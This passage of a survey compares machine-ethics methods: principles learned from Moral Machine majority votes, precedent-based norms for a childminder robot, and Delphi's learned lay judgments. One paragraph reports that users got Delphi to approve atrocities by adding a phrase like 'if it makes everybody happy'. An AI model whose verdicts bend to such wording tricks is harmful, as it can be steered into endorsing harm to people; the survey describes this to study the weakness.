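Awad and colleagues demonstrated their method on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. About 1,200 people had given some 15,500 answers to these dilemmas. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and the researchers recommend a representative sample for real use. In each dilemma, different pedestrians die depending on whether the car continues or swerves. The six duties are to spare as many persons, females, adults,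 law-abiding people, males and young people as possible.

Take a dilemma in which the car can spare one woman who is crossing illegally or two men who are crossing legally. Sparing the woman has the values (1, 1, 1, −1, −2, 0) and sparing the men has (2, −1, 2, 2, 2, 0), with the duties in the order just given. The majority chose the men, so the differentials are (1, −2, 1, 3, 4, 0). From all 16 verdicts, the program learned that an action is preferable if:

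$$
\begin{aligned}
& \Delta\text{female}\ge -3,\ \ \Delta\text{legal}\ge -2,\ \ \Delta\text{young}\ge -1\\
\text{or}\quad & \Delta\text{male}\ge 2,\ \ \Delta\text{legal}\ge -2,\ \ \Delta\text{young}\ge -1
\end{aligned}
$$

Awad and colleagues summarise the public's policy as "spare the legal over the illegal". Their tables support this, since the majority chose the side that was crossing legally in all 16 dilemmas. The legality differential is therefore 3 in every positive case and −3 in every negative one. This observation and the checks that follow are not in the article, but anyone can repeat them from its tables. The single condition Δlegal ≥ −2 would have been complete and consistent. The bounds on females, males and young people are unnecessary for the training cases, and they add gender to a policy that did not depend on it.

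The dilemmas also determined which judgments the public could give. The researchers paired outcomes that differed as much as possible, so legality differed every time and nobody had to choose between a larger and a smaller group that were both breaking the law. The principle still applies to such cases. If four men and one man are all crossing illegally, sparing the four scores −4 for legality and sparing the one scores −1. Sparing the one man satisfies the first clause and sparing the four satisfies neither, so the principle implies that the car should run over the four. In one worked example, the researchers score legality as 0 when everyone is breaking the law, and by that method the two actions come out equal. The 1,200 respondents probably had neither result in mind.

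Sometimes the unnecessary bounds happen to help. When the choice is between a man crossing legally and two boys crossing illegally, neither action satisfies a clause, because the bound on young people rules out saving the man and the bound on legality rules out saving the boys. The simpler condition would have led to sacrificing the boys. The respondents might well have objected to that, but they never faced the choice, because each dilemma contained either only adults or only children.

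To get a more readable policy, the researchers also tried Find-S, a learning method that starts from the narrowest possible clause and widens it just enough to cover each positive case. They present the result as closer to the public's policy, but the table shows that they ran the method on invented verdicts from earlier in the article. They also mistakenly say that the clause covers no negative case. Its bounds are (−1, −4, −1, −3, −4, 0), and the reverse of the dilemma above, (−1, 2, −1, −3, −4, 0), is a negative case that meets all of them. With the majority's real verdicts, Find-S would have produced (−1, −4, −1, 3, −4, −1). The bound of 3 for legality expresses the public's policy clearly, so the method works better than the published result suggests.

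### Ties, circles and majorities

Awad and colleagues also address a problem in MedEthEx and the driving system, where two actions could each supersede the other. They now say that neither is then preferable, and they accept any action to which no other is *strictly* preferable. This helps with the case of the person standing in the road. By GenEth's driving principle, driving on and leaving the lane supersede each other, and so do leaving the lane and braking. But braking supersedes driving on, and driving on doesn't supersede braking, so the car may brake or leave the lane but is not allowed to hit the person. If the brakes fail, only driving on and leaving the lane remain, and the car may again do either.

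Majority voting can cause a different problem when there are more than two options. Suppose a car can save a child, two adults or a cyclist, and the public divides into three equal groups:

- child, then two adults, then cyclist
- two adults, then cyclist, then child
- cyclist, then child, then two adults

Majority verdicts can form a cycle even when every voter ranks the options consistently. For example, two thirds of the public might save the child before the two adults, two thirds the two adults before the cyclist, and two thirds the cyclist before the child. A principle that reproduced these verdicts would leave the car with no acceptable action. Awad and colleagues recommend majority voting for choices between two options and allow for other voting rules, but they also want to apply the learned principle to any number of actions. They mention an alternative by Noothigattu and colleagues,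 who first learn each participant's ranking of all the options and then combine the rankings by a voting rule. This avoids the cycle but does not produce a short principle that people can read.

The researchers checked the principle only on its own training cases and on a worked example with three actions. The Moral Machine had collected about 40 million answers to more than 26 million different dilemmas, so they could have tested how well the principle predicts the public's other choices. They also suggested that the policy could support sparing a driver when the pedestrians are breaking the law. But no passenger was at risk in these 16 dilemmas, so the respondents expressed no view on that.

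Basing a rule on public opinion changes its justification more than its reliability. Awad and colleagues concede that the public can be biased or badly informed and that a majority can oppress a minority. They argue that consulting people promotes democratic values and makes them more willing to accept the technology. A rule, like a tax, can be legitimate in this sense without being the morally best one. But a vote is a poor guide to what people want if its outcome depends on the wording of the question, and the framing experiments found such effects in both laypeople and philosophers. Experts also still choose the features. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is often biased and can greatly influence the outcome, and they suggest letting citizens take part in it.

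### Building up norms from precedents

Judges in common-law countries have long worked without a complete code. A court decides a case and gives its reasons, and later courts have to respect that decision. The philosopher Ilaria Canavotto, with John Horty and Eric Pacuit, proposes that machines acquire norms in this way. The proposal uses the "reason model" of precedent from research on artificial intelligence and law, and is intended for a robot that looks after children. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues), the record of an April 2023 seminar, includes Canavotto's summary of the proposal.

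In the reason model, a decision names a winning side and the reasons that were sufficient for it. Let *U* be the set of reasons that the decision cites, and *L* the set of all reasons on the losing side. The decision then ranks a set of reasons *V* above a set *W* whenever:

$$U\subseteq V\quad\text{and}\quad W\subseteq L$$

If the cited reasons outweighed all the opposing reasons, then those reasons together with any further support would also outweigh the same opposition or a weaker one. A new decision is allowed only if it does not reverse a ranking set by earlier decisions.

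For example, suppose a girl wants to watch television. Her mother promised that she could, but it is past her bedtime. The childminder robot asks the mother, who says yes because of the promise. From then on, the robot ranks a promise above bedtime and can settle the same conflict alone. A week later the same conflict arises, but the girl has also hit her brother. The precedent does not decide this case, because it ranked the promise only above bedtime. The robot asks the father, who says no because she hit her brother. The robot now ranks hitting above a promise, and still ranks a promise above bedtime.

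*Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes norms built up this way as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances. The parents never had to write down a full set of rules, and neither had to be present for every decision.

Asking for the decisive reason also gets more information out of each case than ILP does. For example, the verdict on MedEthEx's chemotherapy case did not show whether the harm alone justified another attempt, so the program had to guess. Under the reason model, an ethicist could have said that the harm was sufficient. That would have settled the case of the patient who refuses tablets for high blood pressure, where harm is the only reason to try again. The model also cannot rank two reasons each above the other, because it rules out any decision that would cause this.

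Consistency has a drawback, however, because early decisions bind later ones. If the father had been home on the first evening and put bedtime before the promise, the robot would have sent the girl to bed on every similar evening afterwards. The order of cases accidentally shifted some philosophers' verdicts too, but precedent makes order matter by design. A court can sometimes escape a bad precedent by pointing to a new reason, but only if the new case contains one. Someone also has to decide what counts as a reason, and whether a slap and a punch count as the same reason.

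Canavotto describes a formal model and a possible application, along with some open questions and work in progress. So far the design has no test results from children or parents.

### Learning from lay judgments

All these methods require someone to convert a situation into features, duty values or reasons. A model that reads ordinary language can skip this step. In an early attempt, which Awad and colleagues mention, Rzepka and Araki built a system that searched the web for people's opinions about a given behaviour, and they claimed 85% agreement with human judgments.

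The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021 and described again in a 2025 journal article. They trained a neural network on about 1.7 million judgments of short descriptions in everyday English. Given a new description, Delphi predicts how people would judge it, for instance as rude or acceptable. Jiang and colleagues tested it mainly by measuring how often people agreed with its answers to new descriptions. Alcaraz and colleagues call Delphi arguably the state of the art among approaches that learn entirely from data, and they find its ability to handle unfamiliar situations impressive.

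Delphi settles a conflict of duties without representing any duties. If a description says that a nurse broke a promise to help a patient in pain, both facts influence the prediction, but no clause or ranking shows how much each counted, so a critic can correct only the answer itself. Alcaraz and colleagues consider the main weakness of such approaches to be that it is unclear what moral information the system has learned, so they prefer to estimate the weights of named reasons from judged cases.

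Delphi's sensitivity to wording is a more practical weakness. After it went online, users soon found they could get it to approve of atrocities by adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy". Adding the phrase could not change GenEth's judgment, because the phrase has no duty value. Delphi must learn from examples which words matter morally, and those examples reflect people's own sensitivity to wording.

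Kim, Hooker and Donaldson object to systems that imitate people's moral judgments. Their objection is sound against anyone who treats Delphi's predictions as a moral authority, but weaker against someone who treats them only as evidence, like an ethicist's verdict. The predictions' value as evidence depends on how reliable lay judgments are, and a large number of judgments doesn't guarantee reliability, since the public can share prejudices just as ethicists can. A single prediction also may not show how closely people are divided. If 55% of people approve of a white lie and 45% condemn it, a model that gives the most common answer will approve.

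A model of lay judgments can also have an explicit structure. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses data on people's judgments to model when they think it is acceptable to cut in line. The model covers far less than Delphi, but a reader can see from it which circumstances excuse breaking the rule.

General language models learn from much more text than the judgments Delphi was trained on. The 2026 studies by Zhu and Lazar and by Wasson and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that such models can cover the relevant moral points well but still lack a stable ranking of them.

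A model may not act on the judgments it can express. In another abstract from the 2023 seminar report that Ciabattoni and colleagues edited, Jan Broersen argues that systems like ChatGPT have a weak form of ethical knowledge but cannot be basing their behaviour on it, because developers add the "guardrails" on behaviour by other means. The abstract contains no measurements, and training methods have changed since then. Still, the difference between judging and acting matters for a care robot. In the Andersons' value-driven agent, the principle that ranks the actions also selects the one that the robot carries out. But a model that correctly calls it wrong to ignore a patient in pain may still ignore one when it controls a robot, so someone would have to test its judgments and its actions separately.

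The table compares the four main approaches.

| | What goes in | How it settles a conflict of duties | What researchers have tested | Whose intuitions remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HedonMed (Lucas and Comstock) | Facts about everyone's happiness, with starting values from experts | It takes any option that is good enough for welfare, and uses rules of thumb when time or information is short | Nothing, since nobody has built it | Those of experts in the starting values, and those of doctors and the public through their power to reject it |
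| Public opinion (Awad and colleagues) | Features chosen by experts, and majority verdicts on dilemmas | Learned clauses with lower bounds; if two actions supersede each other, neither is preferable | Fit to 16 training dilemmas, and a worked example with three actions | Those of the majority about verdicts, and those of experts about features |
| Precedents (Canavotto, with Horty and Pacuit) | Decisions in single cases, with the reasons for them | Earlier rankings of reasons bind later decisions, and a person decides open cases | No trial reported; there is a formal model and a proposed childminder | Those of everyone who decides a case, above all the early ones |
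| Delphi (Jiang and colleagues) | About 1.7 million judgments of short descriptions | A neural network predicts the verdict without an explicit weighing | How often people agree with its answers to new descriptions | Those of the people who supplied the judgments, including shared prejudices |
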